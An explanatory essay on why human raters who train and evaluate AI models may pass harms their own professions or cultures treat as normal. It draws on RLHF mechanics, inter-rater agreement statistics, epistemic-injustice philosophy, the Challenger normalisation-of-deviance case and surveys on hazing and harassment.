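# Can human raters flag harms their own institutions have taught them to see as normal?

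## What do raters do in AI training, and where can a harm slip past them?

Companies that build AI models pay people to judge what the models write. A rater, often called an "annotator" in the research literature, might pick the better of two answers to the same question, or mark a single answer as harmful or harmless (a safety annotation). The company uses these judgements to train the model and to test it before release. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, describes raters' power over an AI system's behaviour as enormous.

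Raters can only report the harms they recognise, and people learn what counts as harm from the places where they live and work. Many trades have a practice that shocks newcomers but seems ordinary to them within a couple of years. Raters from that trade, or from a culture with its own version of the practice, may see nothing wrong with an AI answer that recommends it. The model is then trained as if the answer were fine. It is hard to say how often this happens, partly because the usual checks on raters' work can't detect it.

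### From a rating to a model's behaviour

Developers first train a language model to predict text from a vast collection of human writing. This stage, called pre-training, produces a model that reproduces the patterns in that writing, including the abusive ones. The main way humans correct the model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026) describes the simplest version in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Raters rank several outputs by some criterion, such as how harmful they are. If more than one rater judges the same output, the developer combines their verdicts, perhaps by majority vote. The developer uses the results to train a reward model, a second model that scores new outputs, and then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

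The records of which output raters preferred are the preference data, and a one-line formula usually connects them to the score. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives it as:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here x is the user's prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two replies, and r is the reward model's score. The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers y₁. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, so equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a two-point lead for y₁ gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the raters' choices.

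Suppose one of the two replies contains a harm that the raters don't see as one. They will choose on other grounds, such as clarity or warmth, and the reward model will learn to give higher scores for those qualities. It won't learn to lower a reply's score for the harm. If replies with this harm also tend to sound more confident, and raters like confidence, the model will score those replies higher.

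Asking raters to choose between two replies makes this worse. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative shown, and that both may be wrong. So when both replies recommend the same accepted practice, even a rater who objects to it can't express that objection by choosing between them. Comparisons can also hide how strongly a rater feels, a weakness that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists. According to Lambert, some early projects asked for strength of preference on an eight-point scale but reduced the answers to a binary signal before training. The formula also implicitly assumes that all raters share the same underlying preferences, according to a statistical review also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

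Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the raters' choices, so it depends just as much on what they noticed. Developers also use safety annotations to train a safety classifier, a model that sorts text into harmful and harmless. They can then use the classifier to block outputs or grade a new model, but it isn't trained to catch harms that the annotations omit.

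### Who does the rating in 2026

Crowd workers still do much of the rating work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 states that the company engages workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad outputs).

There is now also a better-paid tier of professionals. Recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups paying white-collar workers to teach AI models their own jobs, and bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) includes laid-off corporate staff, underemployed writers and recent holders of advanced degrees in the workforce. Mercor, one of the companies that recruit these professionals, says it has about 30,000 of them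 on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026).

The same feature follows a former journalist under the pseudonym Katya. On one project, she and several hundred others wrote sample questions, ideal answers and long lists of criteria for what made an answer ideal. Managers didn't tell her whose model she was training or what the project was for. On another project, she graded real conversations with a chatbot for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. Many of the conversations apparently came from people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. A rater in her position could work carefully and still have no idea what a reader in Hanoi would find demeaning.

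Katya's lists of criteria are what developers call rubrics. Lambert explains that in training, a rubric sets out weighted criteria for one prompt, and an AI model grades answers against it. If a professional leaves a harm off a rubric, every grade made with that rubric may miss it, whereas a crowd worker who overlooks a harm gets one rating wrong.

The rest of the raters are AI models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the cost of a human comparison at $2 to $5 and an AI one at about a tenth of that. In the model reports on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) describes giving Claude Sonnet 5.5 about 1,350 pairs of political requests and having another Claude model grade the answers for even-handedness. An AI model also reviewed about 4,100 simulated sessions for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced, an AI model compares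 answers using written principles, so much of the human judgement moves to whoever writes the principles. Anthropic's current set is *Claude’s constitution*, which describes itself as crucial to training. Whether AI raters catch what people miss is a separate empirical question, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that their judgements may inherit the biases of the underlying model.

A single rating can also combine human and machine judgment. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on annotation and found a shift from people producing labels to people checking labels proposed by a model. Workers who check labels tend to confirm a plausible suggestion because disagreeing takes more effort.

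Lambert calls data collection one of the most opaque parts of the process and says that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. He also lists as open questions who the raters are and whether they follow their instructions or their own values. Outsiders therefore can't say how many of the judgements behind a current model came from any one country or profession, which is the first thing they would want to know to guess at its blind spots.

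### Four steps between a harm and a flag

A normalised harm is one that members of a culture, profession or organisation have learned to treat as ordinary or justified. For example, a head chef might ask a chatbot what to do about a trainee who keeps burning the sauce. The chatbot suggests a sensible training plan, but the plan includes berating the trainee loudly in front of everyone so that the lesson sticks. People in many kitchens see this as a normal part of learning the job, even though the chef is publicly humiliating a junior whose pay they control.

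For a flag on that answer to reach the model, four things have to happen:

1. The rater notices the act.
2. The rater counts it as harm.
3. The rater is willing to say so.
4. The flag survives, meaning that other raters don't outvote it and the developer doesn't screen it out.

A rater can miss the harm for ordinary reasons. The harmful advice takes up one sentence of a long answer, and the rater's instructions may focus on whether the plan is practical and the tone polite.

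A rater who does read the sentence, but who trained in such a kitchen, may recognise what it describes and think it good advice, or harsh but necessary. This is the failure most specific to normalised harm. Sometimes people lack the concept they would need to recognise the harm, which the philosopher Miranda Fricker named hermeneutical injustice when the experience they can't make sense of is their own.

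Another rater thinks the advice is bullying and passes it anyway. Munir and colleagues describe data workers in precarious jobs who comply with the client rather than give their honest view, because dissent can cost them money. If the client's examples of harm are all slurs and death threats, flagging bullying in a kitchen looks like a mistake.

Even when a rater flags a harm, the model may not learn from it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a typical process that assigns three raters to each pair of answers and discards any pair with less than 70% agreement. If one rater disagrees with the other two, agreement is 67%, so the pair is discarded.

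The first three failures leave the same record, a rating of "acceptable" or its equivalent. An analyst looking at the data afterwards can't tell whether the rater skimmed the text, agreed with it, or had concerns but kept quiet. Only an outvoted or screened-out flag leaves evidence, and only if the developer keeps the individual ratings. Yet the failures need different remedies. A more pointed question could help a rater who overlooked the sentence, but would do much less for one who read it and agreed with it.

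Because a flag has to pass every step, the losses multiply. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of raters notice the humiliation, half of those count it as harm, 80% of those are willing to say so, and 60% of the resulting flags survive. Then about 22% of potential flags get through (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6). Making every rater perfectly candid would raise that only to 27%. If every rater who noticed the humiliation counted it as harm, it would rise to 43%, and probably higher, since a flag is harder to outvote when more raters raise it.

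### Counting what raters miss

A miss is a harmful item that a rater passes as acceptable, which statisticians call a false negative. Two figures describe how good a rater is: sensitivity, the share of harmful items the rater flags, and specificity, the share of harmless items the rater passes. Suppose a rater reads 1,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful, and 30 of those 100 contain normalised harms.

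| | Rater flags | Rater passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, widely recognised | 57 | 13 | 70 |
| Harmful, normalised | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

This rater flags 60 of the 100 harmful answers, so sensitivity is 60%, and passes 855 of the 900 harmless ones, so specificity is 95%. Overall, the rater judges 91.5% of the answers correctly, but a rater who passed everything would score 90%. Sensitivity is 81% for the widely recognised harms and only 10% for the normalised ones. A developer who looks only at the total would see a rater with room for improvement, and would have no reason to suspect that the rater misses most of the normalised harms.

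The table depends on somebody knowing which answers are harmful. In practice that is the hard part, and people disagree about whether accepted practices are harmful. Developers therefore often measure whether raters agree, which they can do without knowing the right answer.

### Why agreement can't reveal a shared miss

The common agreement statistics are Cohen's kappa for two raters, Fleiss' kappa for a larger group, and Krippendorff's alpha, which also copes with missing ratings. All of them rest on the same idea. They take the agreement that raters actually reached, subtract what chance alone would produce, and divide by the most that raters could have gained over chance:

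κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

This formula does not account for whether the item is actually harmful, so five raters who all pass a harmful answer are in perfect agreement, just as they would be if the answer were harmless. When every rater in the pool misses a harm, which is called a shared miss, the data look the same as if every rater had been right.

Agreement between raters can fall when one of them starts to notice a normalised harm. Suppose five raters judge 100 answers. They all flag 20 that are openly harmful and pass the other 80, of which 10 contain a normalised harm. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement, is 1.00. If one rater is replaced by someone who also flags those 10, the group finds more harm, but kappa falls to 0.88. A manager who watched only kappa would conclude that quality had slipped and would probably blame the new rater. Munir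 and colleagues report that low disagreement is used as a proxy for rater quality, and that the prevailing approach to annotation treats disagreement as noise to remove.

Adding raters doesn't help if they share the same background. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is high in noise and low in bias, meaning that people make many errors but the errors don't lean in one direction. That is plausible for slips of attention, which should mostly cancel out with enough raters. But when a shared upbringing or training has taught raters to see a harm as normal, their errors lean the same way, and adding more raters like them would only make the same wrong judgment look more certain.

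Later checks tend to miss the same harms. Developers can test a reward model on comparisons that they held back from training, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* treats 68% to 75% accuracy as good. But if the same raters judged those comparisons, a reward model scores higher for repeating their shared mistake. Some systems train several reward models and send people the comparisons on which the models disagree most. Models trained on the same unanimous labels will tend to agree about a normalised harm, so such a system is unlikely to send it back to raters.

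The other standard check is the gold label, an answer that the designers have marked as correct. Coyne notes that testing raters against gold labels makes sense when they are meant to extend the designers' judgement, as they were for OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022, whose researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences". The test works as a check for normalised harm only if the designers don't share the norm. If they do, the gold label for the kitchen answer is "harmless", and the one rater who flagged it is recorded as raising a false alarm.

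## How do people learn to see a harm as normal?

A rater who passes the kitchen answer as sound advice has learned to see it that way, and researchers have offered several accounts of how this happens. Philosophers have suggested that people may lack the idea they would need to object, or may know the right word but understand it too narrowly. A sociologist has described engineers who accepted slightly more danger each year, and psychologists have tried to produce a similar drift in a laboratory. A developer needs to know which account fits, because each predicts a different response from the rater to a better question.

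### A harm without a name

In the 1970s, Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University after eight years, worn down by a professor's unwanted sexual advances. When she applied for unemployment benefits, a claims investigator asked why she had left. Wood was at a loss to describe what had happened, according to BroadAgenda, a University of Canberra site, which retells the story from Susan Brownmiller's memoir of the women's movement. She said her reasons were personal, and the office refused the claim. Wood later talked with a group of women who had similar stories. They looked for a name for their shared experience and settled on "sexual harassment".

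Miranda Fricker made the case famous among philosophers in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), as her main example of hermeneutical injustice. By her definition, a person suffers this injustice when she can't make sense of an important social experience, or can't explain it to somebody she needs to tell, and a significant cause is that people like her have had less than a fair share in shaping the concepts everyone uses. Fricker calls this cause hermeneutical marginalisation. A patient whose disease no doctor has yet identified can't explain her experience either, but that is only bad luck unless marginalisation is a significant cause.

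In *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance* (2016), Fricker adds that Wood found the advances upsetting, intimidating and demeaning, and knew that these words didn't capture what was going on. This matters for rating because Wood didn't think everything was fine, even though she lacked the concept.

Most raters read about things that happen to other people, so they are closer to the position of the claims investigator, or even the professor, than to Wood's. Fricker says that the missing concept also kept the professor from grasping the moral significance of his own behaviour, and he had no distress of his own to make him wonder about it. If she is right, a rater who has suffered a nameless harm might hesitate over an answer that a rater who has only inflicted or observed that harm would pass immediately. This extrapolates from a philosopher's reading of one memoir, but a developer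 could check it by recording how long raters take or by giving them an "unsure" button.

### Concepts that others won't take up

The philosophers Rebecca Mason, José Medina, Gaile Pohlhaus and Kristie Dotson replied that the Wood case is unusual, and that marginalised groups often understand their own situation very well but have difficulty explaining it to outsiders. Pohlhaus wrote about people in dominant positions who refuse to learn the concepts that others have developed, and Dotson about listeners who keep using prejudiced concepts when better ones are available. In *Imposed Silences and Shared Hermeneutical Responsibilities*, Medina (2013) argues for a pluralist, context-dependent account, in which the same experience can make sense in one conversation but not in another.

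Fricker accepts the emphasis but says her original account already allowed for such cases. She puts Wood at one end of a range. At the other end is Joe, the hero of Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, whom a religious fanatic is stalking. Joe is educated and middle-class, and he knows exactly what is happening to him and could explain it to almost anyone, but the police form has no category for it. In between are groups with a well-developed understanding that the wider society doesn't share. Fricker's example comes from Mike and Trevor Phillips, who wrote about the children of Caribbean immigrants in post-war Britain. White Britons thought in terms of accepting or rejecting the newcomers. The children didn't see hostility as "rejection" because they were already citizens and had never believed that acceptance was Britain's to give or withhold.

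Fricker and Medina still disagree about blame. Medina holds that individual listeners can be complicit in hermeneutical injustice. Fricker agrees that a closed-minded listener does something wrong, but holds the listener responsible only for that, because she thinks the injustice itself is structural and has no single perpetrator. The disagreement matters in practice because a new category in the rating guidelines could fill a gap in the shared vocabulary, but if the people who write the guidelines have heard of the category and don't want it, someone will have to persuade or overrule them.

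A rater could easily have the same trouble Joe had with the police form. Suppose a rater sees that an answer would humiliate a trainee, but the form offers only "hate", "violence", "sexual content" and "none of these". The rater understands the harm but records it as "none of these". If there is a comment box, the rater can explain, but a reviewer has to understand the comment and believe it.

Fricker also describes a second injustice, testimonial injustice, in which prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credibility than they deserve. She argues that the two reinforce each other. When listeners discount a group's reports, the group's concepts never become widely shared, which makes its next report harder to understand. A developer who discards minority flags as noise could start the same cycle without any prejudice. The flags would never lead to a new category, so next year's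 raters would still have no category for the harm.

People may also keep what they know to themselves. Fricker quotes the novelist Alice Walker on growing up in the segregated American South, where Walker's parents discussed white people "as if they were the weather". The family had a clear moral understanding of racism but no reason to share it with white neighbours, since doing so would have been pointless at best. A rater might likewise see little point in explaining their community's grievances to a technology company for an hourly wage.

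People can also fail to see something that they have the concepts to understand. Charles Mills used the term "white ignorance" for a group's failure to see facts that it would find uncomfortable. Post-war British films about the Second World War left out the African and Caribbean soldiers who fought in it, although every viewer could have understood that they had been there. Fricker thinks people are usually to blame for this kind of ignorance, but usually not for ignorance that comes from lacking a concept. A head chef who has shouted at trainees for twenty years has an obvious motive not to look closely at whether shouting is abuse.

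AI researchers have begun to borrow this vocabulary, usually for a different problem. *From Efficiency to Equity* (Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues, 2025) uses "epistemic injustice" for cases in which a preference model predicts some people's choices much worse than others'. The paper calculates the model's error for each person and measures how unequal the errors are, for instance with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. This could expose a model that ignores a dissenting minority, but not a harm that all the raters missed, because a model that has learned to approve the kitchen answer predicts every rater who approved it equally well.

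### The right word with the wrong boundary

Sexual harassment now has a name and laws against it, but these don't ensure that people recognise a case when they meet one, as Katharine Jenkins argues in *Rape Myths and Domestic Abuse Myths as Hermeneutical Injustices* (2017). Many people believe that a rapist is typically a stranger who uses physical force. If a woman's partner ignored her refusal but there was no struggle, she may know that rape is a serious crime and still not apply the word to what happened to her.

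Jenkins draws on the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between a manifest concept, the official definition people would point to, and an operative concept, which guides what they do. The law may define rape by the absence of consent while a juror, a friend or the victim herself goes by something closer to the myth. Jenkins counts this as hermeneutical injustice because the victim still can't make sense of her experience, even though society has an adequate official definition.

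Jenkins's account makes a fairly specific prediction about raters. Suppose an answer advises a man to track his girlfriend's phone and decide what she may spend. A rater whose operative concept of domestic abuse requires visible injury will answer no to a labelling question, such as "Does this encourage domestic abuse?" The same rater should correctly answer yes to a behaviour question, such as "Does this advise someone to monitor a partner's phone?" Surveys of people who have suffered abuse compare these two kinds of question, and they are the best available test of her account.

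Adding the word "abuse" to the guidelines' list of forbidden content wouldn't help this rater, who already knows the word. A fuller definition might, but a rater who has a respectable name for the behaviour has no reason to look for another. In the kitchen, berating a trainee is called "discipline" or "high standards", and in some relationships checking a partner's phone is called "caring".

### How engineers got used to a danger

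On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped from a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters that rubber O-rings should have sealed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the records and interviewed participants for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that people at NASA and its contractor had mostly followed their own rules, and had come to treat evidence of danger as normal while doing so. She called this the normalisation of deviance. Her account differed from a common explanation, which was that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule.

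Vaughan describes a sequence that recurred over several years:

1. A booster came back from a flight with signs of damage that the design hadn't predicted.
2. Engineers formally acknowledged that the risk was higher than they had thought.
3. They reviewed the evidence, looked for a cause and worked out how much damage the joint could tolerate.
4. They formally accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew again.

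When the shuttle came back safely, engineers took the flight as evidence that they had been right. They then judged the next piece of damage against the new standard rather than the original one. In 1981, when they first found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring in flight, the design allowed for no erosion. By 1985 they expected some, and asked whether the latest case fell within their experience.

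On the evening before the last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather because they feared the cold would stiffen the rings. NASA managers challenged their patchy evidence, and Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation. The danger hadn't become normal to everybody. At least one of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in writing six months earlier that the joint could fail and kill people. But the organisation set a high standard for stopping a launch, and a well-founded worry without enough numbers to support it didn't meet that standard.

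If raters learn norms the way these engineers did, insiders who approve a harmful practice will often have a reasonable-sounding explanation, and newcomers will be more likely to object. A rating project's standards could also loosen over time. Suppose a supervisor approves one borderline answer and adds it to the guidelines as an example of acceptable content. Raters will compare the next borderline answer with that example, and the guidelines will slowly come to permit content that the people who first wrote them would have refused.

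Vaughan's book is a detailed history of one organisation, written after the outcome was known. Many other organisations must have accepted small anomalies for years without a disaster, but historians don't tend to study them. The comparison with harm is also imperfect, because nobody at NASA thought losing a shuttle was acceptable. They misjudged the chance of it and learned of their mistake when the shuttle exploded. In a kitchen, the cooks see the trainee's humiliation every time, and they can go on regarding it as part of the job because no similar event corrects them.

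### An experiment on gradual misconduct, and its collapse

A laboratory test of gradual change would avoid some of these limits. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reported one that seemed ideal. The researchers showed 76 people pictures of a jar containing about $10 in pennies. Each picture came with an estimate of the total, and participants either signed to confirm that it was within 10% of the truth or rejected it. Signing paid 4% of the estimate, but the computer checked one time in ten, and participants lost $5 if they had signed a bad estimate. Signing for a $14 estimate therefore earned 56 cents and carried an average penalty of 50 cents, so participants who could see that it was inflated had almost nothing to gain by signing.

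Half the participants saw honest estimates for ten rounds and then a jump to $14. For the other half, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached the same level. Everyone saw identical estimates in the last six rounds. Reportedly, participants who had seen the gradual rise approved 52% of these final estimates, while those who had seen the jump approved 24%.

A second experiment, with 74 people, tested whether participants had come to believe the inflated figures. After twelve rounds of approving or rejecting estimates, they made their own and earned money for accuracy. Those who had seen the gradual rise estimated that the jar held $11.14 on average, compared with $10.23 for the others. On these figures, the gradual rise increased people's own estimates by about a dollar, and they had also approved estimates well above their own.

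These results should no longer carry any weight. In February 2025, Max Bazerman wrote on the Many Co-Authors page *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* that he no longer stands by the paper's claims. He had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, and it did not confirm the original result. The page also records that Francesca Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four of the paper's studies and that Bazerman never had the raw data. Separately, Uri, Joe and Leif (2023), in *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* on their blog Data Colada, introduced evidence of fraud in four other papers that Gino had co-authored. Gino has denied wrongdoing.

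The failed replication removes what looked like the best evidence that people notice gradual misconduct less readily than sudden misconduct, though it doesn't prove that they notice both equally readily. Gino and Bazerman presented their studies as the first empirical investigation of the effect, and noted that earlier writing on how wrongdoing becomes routine had offered no empirical evidence for the process. Vaughan's history doesn't depend on the experiment, but the experiment no longer supports it.

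### When the line moves with what people see

Another series of experiments provides stronger evidence, though people often overstate what it shows. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed students 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each one was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. They began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The shift persisted despite a warning that blue dots would become rarer, an instruction to be consistent, and a $10 bonus for the five most consistent people. It was also about as large when blue dots became rare all at once as when they did so gradually. This suggests that judgments don't shift because the change is gradual, although a test of 37 students looking at dots can't settle the matter.

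In their seventh study, which resembles a rater's job, they asked 84 students to act as a research ethics board and approve or reject 240 short proposals. For half the students, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. These students became more likely to reject borderline proposals, such as one to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching. The researchers had placed each proposal on a scale from ethical to unethical by averaging the opinions of about 350 online raters. Because the scale itself came from raters, the study can show that the students' judgments shifted, but not whether they became more or less accurate.

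People became stricter when wrongdoing became rare, whereas normalisation would require them to become more lenient as a harm became common. Levari and colleagues tested the effect of something becoming more common only once, in a study of 22 students who judged whether dots were blue. Some students saw a steady mix of dots, while others saw the share of blue dots rise from 6% to 50%. The students who saw the rise became less likely to call borderline dots blue. The paper reports no equivalent test for unethical proposals or anything else with a moral side.

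Later work suggests that the effect depends on what people are judging. *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization of thin, female bodies* (Dolan, 2022) reports experiments in which showing women a disproportionate number of thin bodies changed which weights they judged to be normal. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) reports the effect in judgements of women's bodies but not of men's. Albrecht and Spektor suggest that what people have already learned from their culture may determine whether seeing something more or less often changes their judgement.

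The leading explanation is range-frequency theory, from the psychologist Allen Parducci. It holds that people judge a case partly by where it falls between the most extreme cases they know, and partly by how many of those cases it exceeds:

judgement = w × R + (1 − w) × F

R is the case's position between the mildest and most severe cases, from 0 to 1. F is the share of the other cases that are milder, and w is the weight the person gives to R. Suppose two cooks each remember ten incidents of harsh treatment, ranging in severity from 0 to 10, and both remember one with a severity of 5. R is 0.5 for both. In the first cook's gentle kitchen, eight of the other nine incidents were milder, so F is 0.89. In the second cook's brutal kitchen, only one was milder, so F is 0.11. With equal weights, the first cook scores the incident at 0.69 and the second at 0.31. If both flag anything that scores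 above 0.5, only the first cook flags this incident.

The formula also implies that adding more extreme examples lowers the score of everything below them, because it widens the range. Albrecht and Spektor cite a 2022 study by Levari in which adding range at the rare end of the scale reduced or removed the shift. A rater who reads death threats all morning may therefore find the kitchen answer mild in the afternoon, whatever workplace they come from. Levari's students changed their judgements within a single session, and Albrecht and Spektor say it remains unclear whether the change lasts or fades with the context. A cook's idea of normal treatment took years to form and may work differently.

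Raters might not become stricter when harms are rare in their queue. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) contrast the dot experiments with a large body of older research, mostly on visual search, in which people miss a higher proportion of targets when targets are rare. Finding one bad sentence in a long answer seems more like visual search, while deciding whether that sentence is bad seems more like judging a dot. As models improve and harmful answers become rarer, raters could miss a larger share of them while judging the ones they notice more strictly.

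Simple AI models may not share the human tendency. Albrecht and Spektor trained a very small neural network on a similar task and found that it favoured whichever category had become more common. When one category was scarce, the network recognised only 61% of its members. The network was far too small to represent a modern language model, but they explain that any system trained purely for accuracy tends to favour the common category, because that guess is usually right.

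### Four states of a rater who passes a harm

These accounts describe raters in four different states of mind who would all leave the same record. In three of the states, the rater doesn't count an act as harm, and in the fourth, the rater does but keeps quiet. The table applies all four to the kitchen answer.

| State | What the rater might think | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| No concept | "I wouldn't enjoy that, but I can't say what's wrong with it" | A name and a description, ideally from people who have been through it |
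| Distorted concept | "Bullying is wrong, but this is training" | Questions about the act rather than the label |
| Shifted threshold | "It's a bit harsh, but I've seen far worse" | Fixed examples to compare against, and raters used to gentler workplaces |
| Knowing silence | "That's bullying, and flagging it will only cause me trouble" | Anonymity, pay that doesn't depend on agreeing, and a box on the form |

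A remedy can waste a lot of money if it doesn't address why a rater failed to flag a harm. For example, anonymity doesn't help raters who see nothing to object to, and raters who recognize bullying but stay silent because they need the work don't need a clearer definition of it. When the rater's threshold has shifted, instructions may not be enough. Levari and colleagues found that the shift persisted even when people were both told and paid to keep their standards steady. Fixed examples may do better, since they give the rater something outside memory to compare with, but that study didn't test them.

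A researcher could often tell the states apart with a short interview. The researcher would first ask whether the answer advises shouting at the trainee in front of colleagues. Raters in all four states should say yes, and those who say no have overlooked the sentence. The researcher would then ask whether it counts as bullying, how it compares with a few standard cases, and whether the rater would have flagged it if nobody could trace the flag. A rater with a distorted concept should differ from the others on the bullying question, and a silent rater on the tracing question, provided they trust the researcher enough to answer honestly.

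Some raters won't fit the table. The chef with twenty years of shouting to defend has the concept, and might apply it correctly to someone else's kitchen but not to their own. Another rater may fully understand the objection and still think, after reflection, that the practice is justified. Whether to count that as a miss is a moral question that we can't settle by interviewing the rater.

People can also lack a word for a harm and be ashamed to talk about it. In Brownmiller's account, Carmita Wood was ashamed and embarrassed as well as lost for words, so she might not have ticked a box marked "sexual harassment" even if her claims form had included one. The group she joined gave her a term for what had happened and a room full of women she could safely tell.

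## Do people who were harmed say so when asked?

If Katharine Jenkins is right about distorted concepts, people who have been through an abusive act should often say yes when a survey describes the act and no when it names the abuse. Researchers have asked students, employees and survivors of rape both kinds of question and found this pattern. But respondents may also answer this way because they are afraid or ashamed to use the word, or because the researchers listed acts that aren't abusive. Politeness and tiredness can also keep people from mentioning an act at all.

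### Nine in ten students who wouldn't call it hazing

Hazing is what some clubs, teams and fraternities put people through when they join. In *Hazing in View*, Allan and Madden (2008) surveyed 11,482 students at 53 American colleges and universities. They defined hazing as anything a group expects of its members that humiliates, degrades, abuses or endangers them, whether or not they are willing. Shown a list of more than 30 such behaviours, including drinking until they passed out, going without sleep and acting as another member's servant, 55% of students who belonged to a group reported at least one. Of those students, 91% did not consider that they had experienced hazing.

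In interviews, many students said that hazing meant physical force, such as paddling people or tying them up. Others said that an activity couldn't be hazing if people chose to take part, or if it had a constructive purpose. The belief about force looks like the kind of narrow boundary Jenkins describes. The belief about choice is harder to classify. Many of these students already knew that their college's definition included activities people joined willingly, and they thought the definition was wrong, so they would have learned nothing new from a lesson on what "hazing" means.

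The students had a point about the list. The most common items were drinking games, reported in 26% of memberships, and singing or chanting in public, reported in 17%. A student whose group had done nothing worse could still be counted among the nine in ten. The survey also asked about acts done to the student or to others in the group, so students who had only watched had good reason to say they had not been hazed. Only 12% of invited students took part, which makes the 55% a shaky estimate for students in general.

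Mild items don't explain the whole result, though. Students reported drinking until they were sick or passed out in 12% of memberships, which is dangerous however they felt about it. Only 2% of answers about the effects of these activities mentioned feeling in danger, while 31% mentioned feeling more like part of the group.

An earlier Alfred University survey of about 2,000 college athletes sorted the acts it asked about by seriousness, which allows a partial test of whether the list was too broad. The form defined hazing, but only 12% of athletes said they had experienced it, while 80% reported at least one act that the researchers classed as questionable, alcohol-related or unacceptable. Some 21% were involved in unacceptable acts, meaning ones that were dangerous or potentially criminal. Even if every athlete who reported being hazed was in that 21%, at least about two-fifths of the group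 did not call their experience hazing.

That calculation is weaker than it looks, because the serious category includes acts athletes did to other people, such as prank calls and theft. The other acts in the category were sexual acts, confinement, beatings and abandonment in a strange place. These involved between 6% and 17% of athletes, depending on how much they overlapped, so a gap may or may not remain.

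Fear doesn't explain the athletes' answers very well. Alfred University finds their reluctance understandable, since hazing was a crime in 41 states at the time. But athletes who were afraid of admitting to a crime presumably wouldn't have ticked theft and beatings on the same form. Allan and Madden's students weren't especially secretive either. In 53% of cases, they said another member had posted photographs of the activity on a public website.

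Loyalty and fear mattered more in whether students complained. Of the students who did call their experience hazing, 95% had not told college officials. When asked why, 37% said they didn't want to get the group into trouble, and 20% said they feared what other members would do to them.

### Harassment, rape and reluctance to use the word

When one person answers both questions on the same form, fear of revealing the act can't explain the gap, because the person has revealed it. They may still be afraid to use the word for it. A woman who ticks "unwanted touching" describes a colleague's behaviour, but if she ticks "sexual harassment" she also accuses him of wrongdoing and describes herself as a victim.

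Ilies, Hauserman and colleagues (2003), in *Reported Incidence Rates of Work-Related Sexual Harassment in the United States*, combined 55 probability samples totalling more than 86,000 respondents. On average across the surveys, 58% of women said they had experienced potentially harassing behaviour at work, and 24% said they had experienced sexual harassment. The same women didn't necessarily answer both questions, so differences between the workplaces studied could account for some of the gap.

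Researchers have argued for decades about why some people who report behaviours listed in a survey don't call them sexual harassment. *Workplace sexual harassment* (Nielsen, Skov and colleagues, 2024) describes two sides. One side thinks most people reject the label because the incident wasn't serious, and that lists of behaviours inflate the figures with trivial events. The other side, including the psychologist Louise Fitzgerald, who helped develop the most widely used list, thinks people don't want others to see them as victims or don't know what sexual harassment covers.

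Nielsen and colleagues interviewed 13 people in Denmark who had experienced harassment at work. Most associated the term with touching, coercion and bad intentions. One, Liv (a pseudonym), worked among men who constantly made sexist jokes. She thought the jokes were inappropriate but acceptable because the men made them openly. Another, Dakota, had heard the same stories from so many friends that she thought this was how things were. She changed her mind when younger colleagues started asking her to fetch things from the back room, where men would grope them. A third, Amanda, asked her colleagues if they had similar experiences. They told her to relax, and she began to doubt her own limits.

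Some interviewees took years to settle on a name for what had happened, and several described the #MeToo movement as a turning point. Liv began to reconsider during the interview. If a survey had asked these people "Were you sexually harassed?", their answers could have depended on the year and on whom they had recently spoken to.

Nielsen and colleagues conclude that when people reject the label, it isn't because the experience was unimportant. That seems right for these 13 interviewees, several of whom were distressed by behaviour they wouldn't call harassment. But they had agreed to take part in a study of sexual harassment, and some had previously been treated by a psychologist on the research team, so people with trivial experiences were unlikely to be among them. The interviews show that some people don't apply the label to serious cases, but we can't infer from them how many of the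 women in the 34-point gap had a serious case.

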